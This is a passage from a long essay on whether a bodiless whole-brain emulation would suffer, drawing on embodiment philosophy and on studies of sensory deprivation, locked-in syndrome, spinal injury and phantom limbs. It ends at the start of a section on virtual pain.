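Moravec worried about the loss of sensory input. He wrote that a person floating in a dark, silent tank begins to hallucinate after about twelve hours, and he compared the mind to a television on an empty channel, turning up the amplification in search of a signal. To stay sane, he thought, a transplanted mind would need a consistent picture of a body that senses and moves, which either a real body or a simulated one could supply. Without that picture, even an upload with purely intellectual wishes could go mad. A cruder model might be safer in this respect, because the simple neurons in the fly models stop firing when they receive no input, whereas real brains generate much of their own activity and would stay active without any. An article in The Conversation describes letting all of an upload's sensory neurons stay silent forever as the "quick and dirty solution", and rejects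 it for much the same reason as Moravec.

The body also regulates mood and arousal, largely without our noticing. The brain senses the body's inner state, such as heartbeat, hunger and temperature, through a process called interoception. It receives this information through nerves from the heart, lungs and gut, and through hormones and nutrients in the blood. The information helps the brain keep the body within safe limits, but it also affects how we feel. People whose thyroid gland makes too little hormone often become tired and low, whatever is going on in their lives. An upload without a body could suffer a similar change even if none of its aims were frustrated. Paralysed people are a poor guide to how such an upload would feel, because they still have a heartbeat and hormones.

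The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio gives these signals a central place in the mind. *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (Thompson and Cosmelli, 2011) describes his theory that certain core structures continually map the state of the body, and are crucial both for regulating it and for the feeling of being a self. When someone is afraid, for example, the brain speeds up the heart and tightens the stomach, then registers these changes, and registering them is a large part of what being afraid feels like. If Damasio is right, a bodiless upload might recognise a danger but feel very little about it. This emotional flatness would not be quite what Kurzweil predicted.

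Anil Seth's view that feelings come from predicting and controlling the body's state suggests a different explanation, and one can accept that view without accepting his biological naturalism. When a signal from inside the body differs from the one the brain predicted, the brain can revise the prediction or change the body's state, for instance by making the body sweat or look for food. An upload with no body would never receive the heartbeat it predicted, and nothing it did could produce one. Perhaps its predictions would adapt. If they did not, the upload would face a permanent error it could not correct. Of these theories, this comes closest to offering a mechanism for the depression Kurzweil predicted, but it is only a guess, and not one Kurzweil made.

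Builders cannot avoid the difficulty by leaving out the body's signals. In the fly models' equations, a touch or a smell adds to the incoming signal *g*. A hormone would more naturally alter a cell's threshold or time constants, which those models keep fixed. A human emulation built the same way would have a fixed level of every hormone, even if nobody had chosen it, and no level is obviously neutral. Zero is not a neutral setting for the heart's signal either, because it would represent a stopped heart.

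### Whether a brain without a body would have a normal mind

The discussion so far has assumed that an upload without a body would have an ordinary mind in bad circumstances. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, doubt that a brain alone could have an ordinary mind. They start from the familiar thought experiment in which surgeons keep a person's brain alive in a vat while a supercomputer stimulates its nerves exactly as the body and the world used to. Philosophers usually assume that the brain's experience would be the same as before, and Cosmelli and Thompson ask what the vat would have to do for that to be true.

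The vat would have to supply more blood to each part of the brain as that part became more active, since even a brief shortfall can impair thinking. It would also have to regulate blood glucose. The brain normally raises blood glucose by triggering the release of cortisol and adrenaline from the adrenal glands and holding back insulin from the pancreas. The cortisol then acts on receptors in the brain and helps control the system that released it. The brain's needs change from moment to moment with its activity, so technicians could not schedule supplies in advance. The vat would have to respond to the brain, which would in turn have to keep the vat's workings within limits. Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that a working vat would be "a surrogate body".

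Defenders of the original story can accept this physiology. They usually reply that the body only causes experience, as a power station causes the light in a room, while experience itself consists of brain activity. Cosmelli and Thompson answer that nobody has a clear criterion for separating what causes experience from what makes it up in a system whose parts all affect one another. If the brain processes behind consciousness cannot occur without a body, they argue, we have reason to count the body as part of what makes up experience. In a later paper, they conclude that the minimum biological basis for consciousness includes a living body.

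If they are right, "depressed" is the wrong word. A depressed person has a working mind, so she can recognise her bedroom, follow what her doctor tells her and dread the morning. An emulated brain with no substitute for a body might be in something more like delirium, or it might have no experience at all. The moral difference between these two possibilities is much larger than the difference between either one and depression. Delirium can be terrifying, and an operator who caused it would have done something worse than make someone sad. An emulation with no experience could not suffer. The text link might produce gibberish in both cases, so the operator could not easily tell which he had caused.

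Only part of the argument applies to an emulation as well as to a brain in a vat. A computer runs on electricity, so the emulation's builders could ignore the delivery of glucose to cells except where it changed how the cells behaved. They could not ignore cortisol, because it acts on the brain. Under stress, an upload would signal for cortisol to be released, but without a body none would arrive to help bring the stress response under control, as it normally does.

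The obvious reply is that software can compute the missing signals. Ned Block holds that the right brain state would bring the experience with it, whatever produced that state, even in a brain that formed by chance from drifting particles. Thomas Metzinger, another philosopher, likewise thinks that a suitably stimulated brain in a vat could have the experience you are having as you read this sentence. In *Minding the Body*, Hanna quotes a similar argument from Andy Clark, who is better known for insisting that minds exist to control bodies. On this argument, if consciousness depends on very fast processing and the body is too slow to take part directly, then bodily signals can drive the brain systems responsible without being part of them. It should then not matter whether the signals come from flesh or from a program.

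Medicine gives this reply some support. Many patients with an underactive thyroid recover their energy and mood by taking a daily hormone tablet, so they can do without the gland as long as they get the hormone. But the tablet supplies real hormone to real cells. Its success does not show that a number representing the hormone would have the same effect on feelings in a simulation, if simulated cells can contribute to feelings at all. To conclude that it would, one has to assume functionalism.

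Damasio considered a version of the reply. He granted that a brain in a vat might have some sort of mind if its severed nerves received realistic signals, but added that whoever supplied them would have built a substitute for the body. He also doubted that the signals would match the variety of states that a real body enters in response to the brain's own judgements. Embarrassment shows why matching them is hard. When a man realises that he has insulted his host, his face goes hot, and feeling the heat makes him more embarrassed. The heat has to follow from his own thought, at the right moment and to the right degree, so a recording of someone else's blushes would not work, and software that could produce the right signals would be a model of a body.

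People who think the signals can be computed and people who think a brain needs a body agree, in practice, that an upload should have something that behaves like a body. Kurzweil and Moravec thought so too, and both thought a virtual body would be enough.

Stapleton sets a stricter requirement in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment*. She argues that at least some details of our physiology matter fundamentally to thought and consciousness, and that artificial systems with minds like ours would need an internal bodily life as well as limbs and senses. She also argues that living things use the particular make-up of their insides to avoid a lot of computation, which blurs the usual distinction between a program and whatever runs it. The article in The Conversation gives a simple example of the body saving the brain work, though it involves the outside of the body rather than the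 inside. Soft fingertips mould around a small object, so the brain does not need to send precise commands. The same task is awkward with a thimble on every finger.

Real skin squashes under pressure without any computation, but a virtual body would have to compute this. That makes the job larger, and a builder might not know in advance which details of the body matter to the mind. These difficulties don't make the job impossible without a further premise, such as Seth's link between feeling and life. On that premise, the upload would feel nothing with or without a virtual body. Kurzweil advised giving an upload a body, but a virtual one can spare it distress only if the computed signals are good enough.

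### What a body contributes to a good life

How much the woman loses without a body also depends on what makes a life go well. Imagine that her operator still gives her no body but computes enough of a body's chemistry to keep her calm and cheerful. She and her daughter write to each other, but she wishes she could swim.

Hedonists hold that a good life consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. On this view, she is doing well because she already has good feelings, and a body would matter to her only as a source of feelings. Swimming in the sea might make her happier still, but a body could also give her toothache. A hedonist would have no objection in principle to improving her mood directly instead of giving her the sea. On the same view, an emulation that had no experience because it lacked a body would be neither well off nor badly off.

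On the theory that a life goes well when one gets what one wants, her life goes worse in one respect because she wants to swim and can't, even though she is cheerful. The theory doesn't always imply that having a body is better. A man who spent his last twenty years in pain might never want a body again, and for him the bodiless upload could be the better life. The answer also depends on whose desires we count. Kurzweil's list describes the desires of people who have bodies, and an upload might stop wanting some of these things after a year without one. The operator could speed this up by deleting her wish to swim, but most people would hesitate to say that this benefits her. If removing a desire were as good as satisfying it, he could make her life go perfectly by removing all her desires.

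Other philosophers think that some things, such as friendship and action, are good for us whether or not we enjoy or want them. On that view, even a cheerful upload who had stopped wanting to swim could be missing something. With only a text link, she could still keep up a friendship, finish her book and teach a class, but she could not nurse a sick friend or play the cello. A body would let her do more and share more with others, and a cellist would lose more without one than a novelist would. Someone who thinks physical activity is itself part of a good human life would count the lack of it as a further loss, and would then have to decide whether the standard for a good human life still applies to an upload.

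Kurzweil's argument involves two of these theories, because it begins with what people want and ends with how the upload would feel. If getting what one wants is what matters, the upload is harmed as soon as it cannot achieve its bodily aims, even if it never becomes depressed. For a hedonist, frustrated aims matter only if they make the upload feel worse, so the argument depends entirely on Kurzweil's claim that the upload would become depressed, for which he gave no evidence.

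## What people cut off from their bodies or senses report

No study tests Kurzweil's prediction directly, because nobody has been able to report on living without a body. But some people have lost part of what a bodiless upload would lose. Volunteers have spent days with almost nothing to see, hear or touch. People with locked-in syndrome can think but barely move. Spinal injuries cut off much of the brain's information about the body, and some drugs change the chemical signals that reach the brain through the blood. These cases correspond roughly to the three ways lacking a body might harm an upload: lost sensory input, frustrated aims and missing regulation. None of these people lost everything at once, and all still had a beating heart and a supply of hormones.

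### Days with nothing to see or hear

In 1951 psychologists at McGill University in Montreal began paying students to lie in bed with little to see, hear or touch. In the experiment that Bexton, Heron and Scott published in 1954, 22 male students received $20 a day to lie on a comfortable bed in a lighted cubicle, with breaks for meals and the toilet. Goggles let in light but no shapes, cardboard cuffs extended past their fingertips, and the only sound came from a fan. Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966) report in *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* that the students were surprisingly unwilling to stay. They had vivid hallucinations, did worse on tests of thinking and perception, and wanted something to occupy them, however inane. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, some lasted six days and others gave up after one. One student saw a giant set of false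 teeth floating down a river on a raft, and two felt that they had a second body lying beside them. The hallucinations stopped when they left the cubicle, but headaches and difficulty studying sometimes lasted another 24 hours.

These reports fit Moravec's fear of madness better than Kurzweil's prediction of depression. In *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation*, Doane (1955), a member of the McGill group, proposed that normal perception depends on continual and varied input from the senses. He drew partly on the history of eye surgery. In 1863 a doctor reported that at least seven of his cataract patients became delirious between the second and fourth nights after he bandaged their eyes. The seven were all over sixty, and all recovered. Another doctor later saw delirium in a patient who had been in a dark room before any operation, so surgery cannot be the whole cause. But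 these are case reports, and elderly people in hospital can become delirious even with their eyes uncovered.

Volunteers in the student experiments could often guess what the researchers expected, which weakens the evidence. To test how much this mattered, Orne and Scheibe (1964) put 20 male students, one at a time, in a well-lit room for four hours with a sandwich, iced water and some optional sums. The students could hear traffic and birdsong outside. For ten of them, an experimenter in a white coat took a medical history, left a tray labelled "Emergency Tray" in view, asked for a signature on a release form and pointed out a red alarm button. The experimenter told the other ten that they were a control group. The two groups then differed significantly on several tests that earlier researchers had used to detect the effects of sensory deprivation, although nobody had lost any sensory input.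 The study was too small to show how much of the McGill result came from expectation, but it shows that expectation alone can produce similar effects. If an operator warned a woman before her scan that minds without bodies go mad, the warning might make her upload more likely to do so.

Myers and his colleagues ran a much larger experiment for the US Army, and they measured mood. Of 551 soldiers, 401 volunteered. The researchers randomly chose 176 of them to spend up to 96 hours alone in dark, soundproof cubicles, each with a bed, a toilet and liquid food. An equal number lived almost normally on the base. Afterwards the men rated how well each of 114 adjectives, such as "happy" and "miserable", had described them before, during and after the four days. They also chose a word for how stressed they had felt. The averages below come from the first 16 of the experiment's 23 runs. Higher scores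 mean better mood or more stress.

| | Before | During | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood, isolated men | 61.1 | 38.5 | 51.9 |
| Mood, control group | 65.7 | 58.6 | 62.7 |
| Stress, isolated men | 28.2 | 50.0 | 28.9 |
| Stress, control group | 34.3 | 24.4 | 19.6 |

The isolated men's mood fell by about 23 points on a scale of 0 to 114, compared with 7 points in the control group. The later runs gave much the same result. This is the best evidence here that loss of sensory input lowers mood within days. The average man was close to indifferent on the stress scale, where a score of 50 falls between "indifferent" (48) and "timid" (57), well below "terrible" (87). But some men fared much worse. Sixty-five of the 176 (37 percent) asked to leave early, ten of them within the first day. They mostly complained of boredom and restlessness. A few men thought that someone was hiding in the cubicle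 with them.

The soldiers' reports also give a reason to doubt Moravec's account of how hallucinations build up in the dark. Men in the control group who spent only a short time in the dark reported visual sensations as often, and as vividly, as men who had been there for days. The sensations also did not become more frequent or intense as the isolation went on. Some of what looks like hallucination caused by sensory deprivation may be what most people would report seeing in complete darkness if asked.

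The main weakness of the army experiment is that the men lost several things at once. They were alone, had no cigarettes and could not tell the time, so it is unclear which effects came from silence and which from solitude. They also rated their feelings from memory, an hour or two after leaving. To test whether expectation could explain the results, Myers and his colleagues asked 120 other men to spend half an hour in the cubicles and predict how four days would feel. These men were wrong about most of the specific complaints, but they predicted a mood score of 35.6, close to the 37.8 that the isolated men reported. Expectation therefore cannot easily explain the specific complaints, but it might explain some of the fall in mood, the result closest to what Kurzweil predicted.

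### An hour in a flotation tank

Some people also pay for sensory deprivation in the form of flotation therapy, in which they lie in a dark, quiet pool or tank of water salty enough to keep them afloat. This reduces sights, sounds, smells, tastes and touch, as well as the sense of balance and of where one's limbs are, so in some respects it is more thorough than the McGill cubicle. In *Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2018) measured mood before and after a single hour of floating in 50 people with anxiety or stress disorders, 46 of whom were also depressed. The study had no control group, so any change in mood could have come from an hour's rest or the hope of feeling better rather than from floating.

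Two randomised trials partly solve this problem. Jonsson and Kjellgren (2016) studied 50 people whose questionnaire answers suggested generalised anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent and excessive worry. Half had twelve flotation sessions and half went on a waiting list. The researchers reported *Promising effects of treatment with flotation-REST*, but everyone knew which group they were in, and people on a waiting list have little reason to expect to improve. *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST* (2024) assigned 75 anxious and depressed people to six sessions in a pool or in a reclining chair. The chair is a better comparison because it is restful too. The trial mainly tested whether people would keep coming, and those given a weekly float attended 85 percent of their sessions. The paper also says that in earlier studies a single float eased anxiety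 and depression for more than 48 hours.

Depressed people came back for five floats out of six, which suggests that a loss of sensory input is not enough to make people miserable. One difference from the cubicles is duration, since quiet that is restful for an hour can become an ordeal over four days. But short periods are not always pleasant. *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation* compared people prone to hallucinations with people who were not. Both groups had more experiences resembling psychosis during a short period of near-total deprivation than beforehand or in ordinary seclusion. Seclusion alone made no significant difference. The study measured odd perceptions and beliefs, not depression.

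Consent alone doesn't explain the difference, because the students and soldiers had also agreed to take part and could leave when they liked. But people who float are usually hoping to feel better, while the soldiers had agreed to a test of endurance, and the researchers had urged them not to volunteer unless they seriously meant to finish it. Soldiers who asked to leave felt guilty, and quite a number tried to take the request back. They also had no watch, so they couldn't tell how much longer they had to last.

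Someone held by force has no such freedom. *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments* places isolation, solitary confinement and sensory deprivation on one spectrum, and traces early funding for the research to fears about brainwashing and forced confessions. A bodiless upload's situation could be more like the prisoner's than that of the person floating. She might have agreed to the scan without knowing what the lack of sensation would be like, and she could end it only if her operator had given her a way.

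The floaters, students and soldiers could also feel themselves breathe. Darkness and silence remove most signals from outside the body but leave those from inside, and may make them easier to notice. An upload with no virtual body or sensors would have neither kind of signal. None of these experiments resembles the situation of an upload with a camera and a microphone but no body, which could see and hear but would not feel a heartbeat.

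### Locked-in syndrome

A stroke in the brainstem can cause locked-in syndrome, in which a person is fully conscious but cannot speak or move anything except the eyes. People with this condition often communicate by blinking or looking up and down while someone reads out letters. They are the closest human comparison for Kurzweil's argument about frustrated aims, because they still want most of what other people want but can do very little for themselves.

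For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) asked 168 members of a French patients' association about their lives with almost no movement. Ninety-one replied (54 percent), and the researchers included the 65 who answered enough of the questions. Each rated their present well-being on a scale from −5, for the worst period of their life, to +5, for the best period before the stroke. The researchers counted a rating of 0 or above as happy. On that measure, 47 people (72 percent) were happy, with a median rating of +3, and 18 (28 percent) were not, with a median of −4.

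The response rate is the survey's main weakness. Bruno and colleagues think the people who didn't reply may have been the worst off. The people they left out because of missing answers were in more pain than those they included. Carers also helped with the answers, and some respondents may not have wanted to seem ungrateful. Most of these biases would make the group look happier than it was. But even if all the other 121 people had been unhappy, 47 of the 168 (28 percent) would still have been happy, which is too many to support the claim that a person who loses control of their body is bound to be miserable.

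Some of the other answers are harder to interpret. Fifty-eight percent did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, and even in the happy group only about half wanted resuscitation. Perhaps the happy people who didn't want it were content but dreaded a further decline, or perhaps the happiness rating leaves something out. Only four of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it. Not everyone was still completely locked in when surveyed. About half had recovered some speech and 70 percent some movement in their limbs, and those who could speak again were more likely to be happy.

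Later work suggests that this well-being can last. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) followed 39 patients from 2007 to 2013 for *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*. Nearly 75 percent reported a stable or better quality of life after six years, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, a later article that summarises the results. Patients' level of disability in 2007 did not predict their quality of life in 2013. But a "stable" quality of life could be consistently bad, and the study could only include people who lived long enough to answer twice.

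In their literature review, *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) note that patients' quality of life is better than their relatives and carers tend to assume. Kurzweil was also guessing about a condition he had not experienced. The soldiers who predicted the mood of isolated men so accurately were forecasting only four days. People may be much better at imagining the first days of a loss than the eighth year, the median time since the stroke in the French survey.

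People who had lived with locked-in syndrome for longer were more often happy. Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happy ones had adapted by changing what they valued, while the unhappy ones could not let go of what they had wanted before. They also suggest that unhappy patients may die sooner and so disappear from the sample. If adaptation is the right explanation, whether an upload could adapt too depends on how it works. A patient's brain keeps forming and losing connections, but a model whose connections stayed as they were on the day of the scan might never learn to want different things. For such an upload, patients' unhappy early months would be a better guide than their later years.

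The comparison is limited because people with locked-in syndrome still have bodies, even though they have lost control of them. They can see and hear, and most of the French respondents lived at home with a partner. They also have physical feelings, including pain, which an upload might be spared. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49 percent of 51 patients reported pain. The surveys also exclude the worst cases, because a few people cannot move even their eyes and so cannot answer a questionnaire of this kind. An upload without a text link would be in the same position.

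### Spinal injury and the strength of feelings

A complete spinal cord injury stops signals from passing through the cord between the brain and the body below the injury. It therefore removes some of the information about the inside of the body that people with locked-in syndrome may keep. A high injury also disrupts the nerves that raise heart rate and blood pressure. If the lost information matters for mood, losing it should have some detectable effect on the mood of people with these injuries.

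People with spinal cord injuries are more likely than other people to be depressed, though roughly three in four are not. *Anxiety and Depression in Patients with Traumatic Spinal Cord Injury* cites a meta-analysis by Williams and Murray that put the share with depression at 18.7 to 26.3 percent. The introduction to *Anxiety and Depression after Spinal Cord Injury* gives almost the same range and describes it as about three times the rate in the general population.

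The pooled figure shows how common depression is but is little evidence of its cause. Many of these people live with chronic pain and repeated infections, and some were in a car crash or a bad fall. Estimates of how many have post-traumatic stress disorder range from 6 to 44 percent. The extra depression could come entirely from pain, trauma and lost independence rather than from the missing signals. An upload without a body would have no infections, but it would remember any such accident.

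Researchers have tried to test the effect of signals from the body more directly by asking whether a spinal injury dulls emotion. Damasio's theory suggests that it should, at least for emotions such as fear that involve strong bodily reactions. Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016), in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, discuss a study by Pistoia and colleagues that compared people who had complete spinal injuries with healthy people. The injured group recognised emotions in photographs of faces as well as the healthy group did, but had difficulty judging their own emotional reactions to frightening and angry scenes. This roughly fits Damasio's theory, although difficulty judging a feeling doesn't show that the feeling is weaker.

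Other findings are mixed on whether spinal cord injury dulls emotion. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (2025) cites evidence that people with these injuries tend to work out what others feel by reasoning instead of simulating the feeling themselves, which is consistent with some dulling. It also cites work suggesting that the part of the nervous system that prepares the body for danger becomes overreactive after an injury. *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* (2022) suggests that losing signals from the body may weaken people's ability to regulate emotion. Someone who regulates fear badly might feel more of it. The high rates of depression and trauma among people with spinal injuries also make it hard to believe that these injuries flatten unpleasant feelings in general. At most, the evidence supports a change in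 a few emotions in some people.

Even a clear answer about spinal injury would not settle the matter for uploads, because an upload without a real or simulated body would lack signals that people with these injuries still receive. The vagus nerve links the internal organs to the brain without passing through the spinal cord, and hormones still reach the brain in the blood. If people with complete injuries feel as much fear as before, these signals may be the reason.

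### Depression from the blood

The evidence so far has concerned what people lose when signals from the body stop, but these signals can also cause depression. Interferon-alpha is a protein that the immune system produces to fight viruses, and for many years doctors injected a manufactured form of it to treat hepatitis C. *Can Antidepressants Prevent Pegylated Interferon-α/Ribavirin-Associated Depression in Patients with Chronic Hepatitis C* reports that 20 to 40 percent of patients developed major depression and about 70 percent had mild to moderate depressive symptoms.

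Reported rates of depression in patients treated with interferon vary greatly with how researchers look for it. In *The role of circulatory systemic environment in predicting interferon-alpha–induced depression*, researchers interviewed 33 patients at the start of treatment and after 4, 8, 12 and 24 weeks, and nine (27 percent) became depressed. The study was small and selective, and had no untreated group for comparison. *Recurrence of depressive disorders after interferon-induced depression* reports only 282 new cases in a cohort of 24,989 treated patients. The researchers had first excluded 3,255 people who had recently had depression or taken antidepressants, so the rate among the rest was about 1.3 percent. Part of the gap must come from that exclusion, and part probably comes from the method, since regular interviews will find people who never mention their low mood to a doctor.

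Whatever the true rate, interferon probably causes some of these cases of depression. In the large cohort, the patients who became depressed had received higher doses than those who did not. Having hepatitis C could itself make patients feel low, and many also took a second drug, but neither explains why depression was associated with higher doses of interferon.

This complicates Kurzweil's argument, because if a body can cause depression through the blood, an upload without a body would escape that kind of depression. A virtual body that copied a real one too closely could bring it back, because a simulated infection might lower the upload's mood as a real infection does.

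An emulation without a body could still feel ill, because the model brain would run at some fixed level of each hormone. If the builders scanned a woman who had died of a severe infection and took the settings from measurements made in her last hours, they might keep her in the state of a very ill person, with no immune system that could ever return to normal. The interferon patients' bodies went on producing and clearing other hormones, so their cases show that a single signal can lower mood in an otherwise working system, but not what would happen if every such signal were missing or fixed.

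### How quickly, and how depressed

Kurzweil's "quickly" is easier to defend if he meant distress rather than depression in the medical sense. The isolated soldiers felt worse within four days, some of the McGill students gave up after one, and bandaged patients became delirious within a few nights. Medical depression usually takes longer, and doctors do not normally diagnose it until symptoms have lasted two weeks. The nine interferon patients who became depressed did so between weeks 8 and 24 of treatment, even though the drug was acting on them from the start. These periods are measured in time as a person experiences it, so an upload run much faster than a human brain could go through weeks of isolation during a single afternoon for its operator.

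Kurzweil's prediction that a mind without a body would be depressed holds for some people cut off from their bodies, but far from all. Twenty-eight percent of the locked-in respondents were unhappy, and around a quarter or fewer of people with spinal injuries are depressed. Those rates are still high enough to worry anyone planning to start an upload with no body. For people who lose most of their sensory input, there is better evidence of boredom, confusion and hallucination than of depression, though even those effects partly reflect what the volunteers expected.

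How much of this applies to the dead woman's upload depends on what her operator provides. If he gives her sight, hearing, a way to talk to her daughter and a good enough model of her body's chemistry, her situation is somewhat like that of a person with locked-in syndrome, and she has a fair chance of adapting if her brain model can change. If he gives her only the text link, the isolation experiments suggest she could be in distress within days. If he leaves out the chemistry as well, no group of people resembles her closely enough to predict how she would fare.

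## What kind of body would be enough

If an operator gives a dead woman's upload no body and only a text channel, she may become distressed within days. The operator could instead give her a simulated body, a robotic one, or one unlike any she has had. Another option is to leave her without a body and alter her mind so that she doesn't miss having one.

*Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* (Linssen and Lemmens, 2016) says that a living body sustains and protects the brain and connects it to the world. An emulation needs no oxygen, so a computer can take over the work of sustaining and protecting it. Something still has to connect it to the world, because a brain's only contact with the world is through the nerve impulses it receives from the eyes, skin and muscles and those it sends back. The operator would also have to replace the hormones that reach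 the brain in the blood, because they affect mood.

### A body in a simulated world

Linssen and Lemmens suggest copying the spinal cord as well as the brain, and perhaps the nerves as far as the muscles, because researchers understand the signals there better than those deep in the brain. When the woman decides to lift a cup, her model sends spikes towards the muscles of her arm. The body program calculates how far each muscle contracts and what the hand meets, then returns the spikes that her joints and skin would have sent. It has to do the same for her internal organs, so if her model signals the heart to speed up, the program has to return the signals of a faster heartbeat. The blog Supply Side Liberal advises people who hope to be emulated to have their whole bodies frozen, not just their heads, partly because the gut contains so many neurons. Having the whole body would also save the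 builders from guessing some of its details.

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes a nearly minimal virtual body. A digital person sits in a virtual office, types on a virtual keyboard, answers email and makes video calls with a virtual face and voice. He thinks a "good enough" body could be quite simple, because being able to talk, read and type would let the person do a lot. He is probably right about work, but a body that is good enough for a job may not keep someone well. In a longer scenario, Karnofsky has regulators guarantee digital people ample virtual food and water. The guarantee makes sense because a faithful copy of a brain would get hungry and need some signal that it had eaten.

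The woman's daughter could talk to her on a screen but could not hold her. In *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think*, Kurzweil (2000) imagined microscopic robots that would sit beside a living person's nerve fibres, block the signals from the real senses and replace them with signals from a virtual place. The daughter could then visit her mother's world and feel the hug. Kurzweil expected people to be doing this in 2029, but nobody has built such robots.

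A virtual body is unconvincing when its signals don't fit together. Linssen and Lemmens cite experiments in which people lost the sense of being present because the virtual body responded late, its posture looked different from how it felt, or they felt an object in one place and saw it in another. Unlike those people, an upload could not end the experience by taking off a headset, and she would depend on whoever ran the simulated world for everything she saw and touched.

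### A robot body

A robot body would give the upload sight and sound through cameras and microphones, and her commands would move real limbs. She could swim in the sea, and she could hold her daughter, which a simulation allows only if the daughter can enter it. Linssen and Lemmens expect the computer to stay somewhere safe and control the robot by radio, so that she would survive if the robot were crushed. Radio control would limit the robot's range and add some delay, which would seem longer if her model ran faster than a human brain. At ten times normal speed, a lag of a twentieth of a second would feel like half a second.

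People adapt quickly to controlling very crude robots. Linssen and Lemmens describe a camera and microphone on a wheeled platform, which an operator steers while seeing through the camera. The operator soon feels present where the robot is, and if someone holds it over a cliff, his skin reacts as if he were in danger. But he has a heart that can race and palms that can sweat, and the robot has neither, so an upload would need a simulated heartbeat and simulated hormones even with a robot body.

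On the Partisan Review panel, Kurzweil proposed virtual bodies and physical ones that nanotechnology would build atom by atom. He said bodies are easier to replicate than brains. The fly models support this claim for limbs, since Eon's simulated body was much more complete than its brain model. But that body reproduces a fly's movement and not its digestion, and copying the organs that help regulate mood would be a harder test of the claim. A perfect physical copy would also age unless its designers prevented it.

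### The body a brain expects

Many people who lose an arm still feel it. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025) reports brain scans of three adults before a planned amputation and for between six months and five years afterwards. All three had vivid phantom hands and could move the missing fingers at will. These movements produced activity in the brain's map of the body that closely resembled the activity their real fingers had produced. The researchers trained a program on scans from before the operation, then used it to identify which phantom finger a participant was moving. It was right about 90 percent of the time for one person after 18 months, and 67 percent for another after five years, well above chance in both cases. Twenty-six people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier had similar maps of the hand.

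Other evidence suggests that the map does change. In *Hand-to-Face Remapping But No Differences in Temporal Discrimination*, researchers brushed the faces of arm amputees with a cotton bud, and 42.1 percent felt something in the missing hand. Both results may be right, since a touch on the cheek could come to evoke feeling in the hand without the hand's own map moving. Either way, the brain still represents the missing hand, so an upload with no body might feel an entire phantom body.

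Some people have the opposite problem, a healthy limb that seems not to belong. Doctors call this body integrity dysphoria. *The Girl Who Wants to Get Rid of Her Left Leg* (Kasten, 2023) explains that people with the condition can feel and move the limb but can't accept it as part of themselves. *Body Integrity Identity Disorder* (Blom, Hennekam and Denys, 2012) reports a survey of 54 people with the condition. Thirty wanted an amputation and nearly all the others wanted to be paralysed, mainly to feel complete. The wish began at about age seven on average. One person said they could feel the exact line where the leg should end.

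In *The hidden side of body integrity dysphoria* (2025), Zapparoli, Paulesu and colleagues studied nine men who wanted to lose the left leg above the knee. An experimenter marked the line where each man wanted the amputation and ran a finger slowly along his thigh while he lay in a scanner. Touching the unwanted leg produced more brain activity than touch did in 14 healthy people, mostly in networks that respond to reward and pain. Some of the difference was greatest just after the finger had crossed the line.

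*Why embodiment does not make mind copying impossible*, a blog post by SelfAwarePatterns, takes this condition as a sign that every brain has strong expectations about its body. An upload would then need a virtual body, or a robot similar to the original body, at least at first. The conclusion is reasonable, but phantom limbs support it better than the wish for amputation does. The men in the scanner spent several hours a day thinking about amputation, which could itself have changed how their brains responded to touch. Fifteen of the people Blom and colleagues surveyed said that the part they wanted to lose had changed over time, which is hard to explain if the brain's map of the body is fixed from birth. Kasten writes that the cause is still unknown.

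### How far the expectation can change

Vice's *The VR Experience That Might Make You Less Afraid to Die* describes how experimenters can persuade people that a rubber hand is their own. They hide the person's real hand, put a rubber one nearby and stroke both at the same time. If someone then threatens the rubber hand with a hammer, the person's brain responds as if the real hand were in danger.

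Longer-lasting additions can become part of the body too. In *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, Sandberg describes the researcher Kevin Warwick, who had a transponder chip implanted in 1998. Warwick came to experience certain machines as part of his body and felt a loss when the chip came out. Todd Huffman had a magnet implanted in a fingertip and learned to sense motors and live cables. When he touches a pan on an induction stove, he can tell magnetic vibration from mechanical vibration.

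These cases suggest that a brain accepts new parts more easily than it gives up old ones. Warwick and Huffman kept the bodies they had, and the rubber hand stood in for a real hand that was still attached. The amputees did lose a hand, but their brains kept a map of it for decades. Schone and colleagues note that an artificial limb controlled directly by the brain could rely on that map for years. An upload's new arms could use her old map in the same way.

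She would find it much harder to adapt to a body unlike her original one. In Kurzweil's later work, according to The New York Review of Books, people construct several virtual bodies for themselves at will. Linssen and Lemmens expect a trained brain to settle into a new body almost at once, but they are more cautious about the bodies of a snake and a crow. Slithering and flying depend on circuits in the spine and lower brain that humans lack. The builders might swap in those circuits along with the body, though Linssen and Lemmens call this speculative. Wings might suit the woman better than a snake's body, because her brain's map of her arms could control them. As a snake, she might feel phantom arms. If her brain model couldn't form new connections, she might never learn to use either body.

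She would also have to be recognisable to other people. Kurzweil illustrates this, perhaps unintentionally, in a story about Winston, who dies in an accident and survives as an upload. When he meets his friend Nellie in a virtual Paris café, he looks 20 years old and muscular, and she asks why he always wears that body when she likes his real one. A daughter might find it even harder to talk to a parent who had the body of a crow.

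All this favours starting the woman in a body close to her old one and letting her change it gradually. The new body need not reproduce the condition that killed her, such as a failing heart. Someone who had long wanted a leg removed could try a virtual body without it, which avoids surgeons' usual objection that amputation is permanent.

### Whether a virtual body should feel pain

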